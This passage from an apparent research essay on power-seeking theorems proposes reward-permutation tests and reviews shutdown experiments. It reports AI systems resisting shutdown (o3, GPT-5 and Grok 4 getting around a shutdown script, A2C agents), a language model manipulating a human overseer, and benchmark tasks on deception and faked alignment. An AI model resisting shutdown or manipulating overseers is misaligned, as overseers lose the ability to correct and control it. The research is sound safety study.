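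Later work found that training does make some problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. After training, the model could solve a noticeable share of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the gain didn't show in the total. However, failing 256 times doesn't prove that the base model could never succeed. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

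Reinforcement learning can also produce new behaviour by improving the steps that make it up. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes each step of a solution more reliable, so that long chains of steps become practical. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes 50 steps about once in 55 million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 8% of attempts. Training on shorter problems could produce this improvement without the model ever completing a long one. Similarly, a model that practises the separate steps of a long shutdown-avoidance plan on harmless tasks could become able to carry out the whole plan, even if it never did so in training.

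A small number of changes can account for most of the gain from training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) generated text with a base model, but used the trained version's top choice of next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Training also does more than make the base model's likeliest solutions more likely, since doing only that did not consistently recover the gain on a difficult mathematics competition.

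Evidence from inside the networks is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features that had no detectable role in reasoning early in training and a clearly positive one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. These findings can both be true because they concern different features, and training can give an existing feature a new role in reasoning.

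To judge retargetability, it helps to know how often a model produces a behaviour before training rewards it. Yue and colleagues sampled 8 responses to each of 128 problems per batch, or 1,024 responses in total. At that batch size, a behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand appears about once per batch, so rewarding it can take effect quickly. A behaviour with a probability of one in a hundred million appears about once in 98,000 batches. Permuting the rewards could therefore retarget the model towards the more common behaviour but, in practice, not directly towards the rarer one.

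Developers sometimes add a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best policy under the usual form of this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

base probability × e^(reward/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model in the three-outcome example shuts down 98% of the time and enters each room 1% of the time. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the best policy favours the rooms in four of the six orders if β is 1 but in only two if β is 2. In one test, Yue and colleagues used a penalty of 0.001 with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. At that strength the reward could outweigh almost any starting probability, so the main obstacle is that the model has to produce the response at least once.

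The formula also suggests how a model will behave in situations that reinforcement learning never covered. With no reward there, the best penalised policy is the same as the base model's, rather than the policy for a goal drawn at random from all compatible goals. In a real model, shared parameters will shift behaviour away from the base model's, in a direction that depends on which situations the model represents as similar. The base model's response to a shutdown request is therefore a more sensible first guess than either DQN's blindness or Krakovna and Kramar's n/(n + 1), and developers can measure it by sampling.

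That guess is weaker for models whose later training differs from these experiments. Yue and colleagues mainly tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on problems without any interaction, and they suggest that better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment could extend what models can solve. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, had this effect. A model can therefore learn from its teacher how to avoid shutdown, even if its base model couldn't do so and it never discovered a way by exploring.

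## Testing the prediction on trained agents

An experimenter can settle some of these questions by training many agents that differ only in which outcome gets which reward, then counting how many choose from the larger set of options. No published experiment appears to have done this, though several come close. The test would take little compute in a small environment.

### Designing the test

The three-outcome example would do as the environment, because we know its ratio of options and can compute the best choice for every order of the rewards. The procedure could be:

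1. Pick three different reward values, assign them to shutdown and the two rooms in a random order, and train a new agent on the result.
2. Repeat this with new values, a new order and a new random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the random moves in training.
3. Begin with tabular agents that see the full state and explore thoroughly. About two thirds of them should go right. If they don't, something is wrong with the set-up.
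4. Change one thing at a time: hide which door leads to which room, replace the table with a network, or cut the number of training episodes.
5. For half of the agents, swap the two sides, so that a network's bias towards one direction doesn't look like a preference for survival.

Each change in step 4 can shift the share in the three-outcome example, as earlier sections showed. If someone made all three at once and the share fell to one half, nobody could tell which change caused the drop.

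The share of agents that avoid shutdown isn't enough on its own, so the experimenter also has to record which outcome each agent reached and check that the choice changes when the rewards do. An agent that ignored its rewards and picked one of the three outcomes at random would avoid shutdown two thirds of the time, and so would one that always picked the worst outcome. Every rule that depends only on expected utility has this average over the six orders, because its chances of picking the outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0 add up to 1, and shutdown has each of these rewards in a third of the orders. A share far above two thirds needs the same check, because it could come from a bias in the network, as with the fitted line that went right in all six orders.

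### How many agents it takes

Suppose we want to tell a true rate of two thirds, p₁, from a rate of one half, p₀. The usual approximation for the number of independent agents is

n = [(1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called the test's statistical power (unrelated to POWER). This gives (0.98 + 0.40)² / 0.167², or about 70 agents. At least 44 of the 70 would have to go right for the result to be significant, and we would expect about 47 if the true rate were two thirds.

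| Comparison | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| Two thirds (two rooms) against one half | about 70 |
| Nine tenths (nine rooms) against one half | about 12 |
| Three quarters (three rooms) against two thirds | about 240 |
| Two groups of trained agents, one at two thirds and one at one half | about 140 in each group |

Testing whether agents have the predicted tendency at all takes by far the fewest agents in an environment with nine rooms. Testing whether the tendency grows with the number of rooms, as the theorem implies for agents that meet its conditions, takes many more.

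A nonsignificant result would not show that the rate is one half. If 40 of 70 agents went right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 68%, which includes both one half and two thirds. Because the theorem is proved, a true rate of one half would show that these agents fail one of its conditions, not that the theorem is false.

### Seeds, orbits and ties

The calculation assumes 70 independent agents. Suppose an experimenter instead picks ten reward functions and trains seven agents on each, with different seeds. Agents with the same reward function will tend to make the same choice. If m agents share each reward function and their choices have a correlation of ρ, then n agents carry as much information as

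n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 70 agents are worth about 18. With a correlation of 1, they are worth ten, however many seeds the experimenter adds.

Using whole orbits has the opposite effect, so the formula for independent agents overstates the uncertainty. If the experimenter takes 12 sets of three values and trains one agent on each of the six orders of each set, perfect learners will go right in exactly 48 of the 72 cases every time. In 72 independent draws, the count would typically vary by about 4 in either direction.

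The number of seeds also matters because the theorem counts reward functions by which side training on each one is more likely to lead to, and a few runs can misidentify that side. If training on some reward function leads right 60% of the time, a majority of runs will lead left in about 32% of experiments with five runs and about 15% of experiments with 25 runs.

Ties can make an agent that satisfies the theorem appear to violate it. The satisficer from the second section favours the rooms in two orders and is equally likely to choose either side in the other four. With an odd number of runs per order, the agent must choose one side more often in each tied order, and which side is a matter of chance. In 31% of experiments, it would choose shutdown more often in at least three of the four, and the rooms would seem to lack their two-to-one majority. Experimenters should therefore report separately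 any orders that are too close to call, instead of assigning each to one side.

### POWER in simulated mazes

Researchers have calculated POWER in much larger worlds than the three-outcome example. Gladstone AI, an AI company, released POWERplay, an open-source program that estimates the POWER of states in an MDP and handles some environments with two agents. Edouard Harris, a co-founder, used it to study a maze of 31 cells with one agent standing for a human and another for an AI.

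Harris drew the two agents' rewards independently, at random between 0 and 1, for each of the 961 combinations of positions. The human agent learned its policies first. The AI agent then learned the best responses to them, on the assumption that an AI learns much faster than a person. When both agents were short-sighted, the AI had most POWER at junctions, where it had the most moves. The human had less POWER when the AI stood at a junction, even though their goals were unrelated.

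Harris then stopped the agents from sharing a cell. With a long planning horizon, the AI had the most POWER in positions from which it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared quite abruptly as the discount rate rose, which surprised the researchers. A test on trained agents should therefore try several discount rates.

Harris measured how much value states offer on average across many reward functions, as in the theorems, using computed policies with full observation. This average can't show what a network would learn from any of those reward functions. Harris also says the conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation. For the test above, POWERplay would be most useful in the tabular baseline.

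### Small agents with a button that delays shutdown

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained tabular agents to collect coins in small grids. In their main example, the agent is shut down after four steps unless it presses a button that delays shutdown by four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. Ten agents trained with the coins' values as reward learned to press the button almost every time.

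The agents appeared to avoid shutdown, but they were also collecting the best coin. Separating the two motives would require putting the best coin where the agent could get it only by not pressing the button.

Another experiment by Thornley and colleagues comes closest to permuting the rewards. They fixed one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's from 0.01 to 100, with ten agents for each value. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change an optimal agent's choice, so changing the second coin's value from 4 to 1/4 has the same effect as swapping the coins' original values of 1 and 4. If each coin is available on only one length of run, the experiment covers many pairs of rewards in both orders. But with one coin on each side, the counting argument guarantees only a tie. Putting two coins beyond the button, with time to collect only one, would turn this into the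 three-outcome test.

The choice of algorithm also matters. Thornley and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Leike and others that trained agents in the same grid with two deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The agent trained with A2C learned to resist shutdown, while the agent trained with Rainbow allowed it. An experimenter who compared a table with a network and changed the algorithm at the same time could mistake one effect for the other.

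Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the coin experiments to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, on 976 small grids for 100 million steps, using five seeds for each, and tested them on 200 grids with new layouts. In each new grid, the agents trained on coin values chose one length of run with a probability very close to 1, which gives them a neutrality score of 0. An agent that chooses equally often between two lengths scores 1. Agents that always delay shutdown and agents that never do both score 0, so the score doesn't show whether the trained agents favoured delaying shutdown.

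To remove the preference, Cullen and colleagues also trained agents on a reward that shrinks when an agent repeats a length it has already chosen. These agents scored about 0.75 for PPO and 0.77 for A2C. They also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64%. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such an agent would keep choosing short runs half the time even if a longer one offered far more coins. The shrinking reward matters for the power-seeking theorems because it depends on the length of the run and on earlier choices. No permutation of coin values could produce it, so a count over those permutations leaves it out.

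The new grids would also be suitable for testing Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training draws a goal at random from all the goals compatible with training. An experimenter would keep the training reward fixed, vary only the seed, and measure the share of agents that delay shutdown in a new situation whose rewards were not determined by training. Five seeds would be far too few to estimate this share.

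Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on written descriptions of similar choices. After training on coin values, it pressed the button in all 1,000 test prompts. Every prompt tested the same order of rewards, with the more valuable coin behind the button, so a model that simply chose the larger number would do the same. If the two numbers were swapped, that model would never press the button.

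In a separate test with 100 prompts, the model could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. It did so in 91% of cases after training on coin values and in 47% after training on the reward that discourages repeated lengths. Changing the training reward therefore changed how often the model influenced the overseer, which is some evidence that training can retarget the model. Two reward functions are too few to show whether most reward functions would encourage this behavior.

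### Shutdown tests on language models

With larger language models, researchers have mostly varied the instructions instead of the rewards. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved mathematics problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, the models saw a notice that their next request would run a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the script and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs.

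When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction had priority over all others lowered its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models if the prompt also explained how to let the shutdown happen. Thorstad concludes that one study of one task provides little evidence, especially when most of the resistance that remained after a clear request came from one model.

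A sentence in the prompt changed the rate by up to about 90 percentage points, with no change to the models' training rewards. Experiments that permute training rewards therefore have to keep the prompt fixed, or a change in wording could hide the effect of the rewards.

### One model followed through training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common, using 16 checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open 7-billion-parameter language model. Its developers first trained it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then to prefer better responses to worse ones (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally with RLVR.

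The test questions came from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks. He, Li and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) to test whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The tasks fall into six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one task, the model helps to organise a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. It must then say whether it would consider "indirect or subtle approaches" to managing them.

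Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour. A score of at least 0.5 counted as positive. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same responses.

| Checkpoint | Positive tasks out of 76 | Rate | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% | 75% |
| DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% | 64% |
| RLVR, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 24–45% | 66% |
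| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% | 55% |
| RLVR, step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% | 62% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% | 78% |
| RLVR, final | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% | 88% |

The rate rose from 25.0% to 46.1% and then fell to 11.8%. More than half of the rise had happened by the end of DPO, before reinforcement learning began. The peak is a single checkpoint, step 200, where nine more tasks were positive than at step 175. Six of those nine were no longer positive by step 275. So the evidence that reinforcement learning first raised the rate is weak.

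The fall is better supported. Between SFT and the final model, 13 tasks changed from positive to negative and three changed the other way. An exact two-sided test on those 16 tasks gives a p-value of about 0.02. Alparslan and colleagues report one-sided tests on the scores, with p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in the body. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5% at SFT to 22.4% at the end. For that version, 17 tasks changed to negative and seven to positive, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

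The judges agreed on 68.75% of labels on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate. Much of that agreement may be due to chance. At step 200, two judges who each gave positive labels at random to 46% of the responses would agree about half the time, and the real judges agreed 55% of the time. At the final checkpoint, two judges labelling at random at a rate of 12% would agree 79% of the time, and the real judges agreed 88% of the time. Alparslan and colleagues recommend caution about the absolute rates and suggest that people check a sample of the labels.

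They also tested whether the alarming tone of some prompts explained the pattern. Prompt framing accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores, and removing a pattern linked to harmful wording left the average at every checkpoint unchanged. That second check would be uninformative if they centred the scores first, because the averages then couldn't change. Each response also stopped at 1,024 tokens, so if later checkpoints reasoned for longer before answering, the text the judge scored would have included less of what they decided to do.

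Alparslan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this model family, benchmark and judging method. A positive score shows that instrumental reasoning appeared in a response, not that the model has an instrumental goal. A lower score could mean that the model reasons this way less often or only that it writes the reasoning down less often. They suggest that a reward for correct mathematics and code gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or preserve itself, but they did not compare this reward with others.

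A test of the theorems must compare different reward functions at the same point in training, as the theorems do. The OLMo-3 study instead keeps the reward the same and follows the model over time. Suppose an agent in the three-outcome example begins by going right half the time. Training lowers that rate to 0% if shutdown is worth 10 and raises it to 100% if room A is worth 10. Both reward functions are in the same orbit, in which four of the six orders favour going right, but neither training curve alone shows that majority.

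Even if the OLMo developers had drawn their reward at random from such an orbit, one falling curve would be weak evidence. It would occur in a third of cases if the two-to-one tendency held and in half of cases if there were no tendency. Someone who gave the tendency a 50% chance beforehand would lower that to 40%. A rising curve would have been just as inconclusive. The larger OLMo model adds little to this comparison because it comes from the same training pipeline.

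A direct test on a language model would start many copies from one checkpoint and train them on permuted rewards. The coin prompts that Cullen and colleagues wrote would need small changes, so that one coin is available without pressing the button and pressing it gives a choice of two. Six orders of the rewards with 12 seeds each would take 72 training runs, which is feasible for a model with 3 billion parameters. All 72 would start with the same pretrained tendencies, so the result would apply only to that base model. An estimate for language models in general would require repeating the experiment with many other base models.
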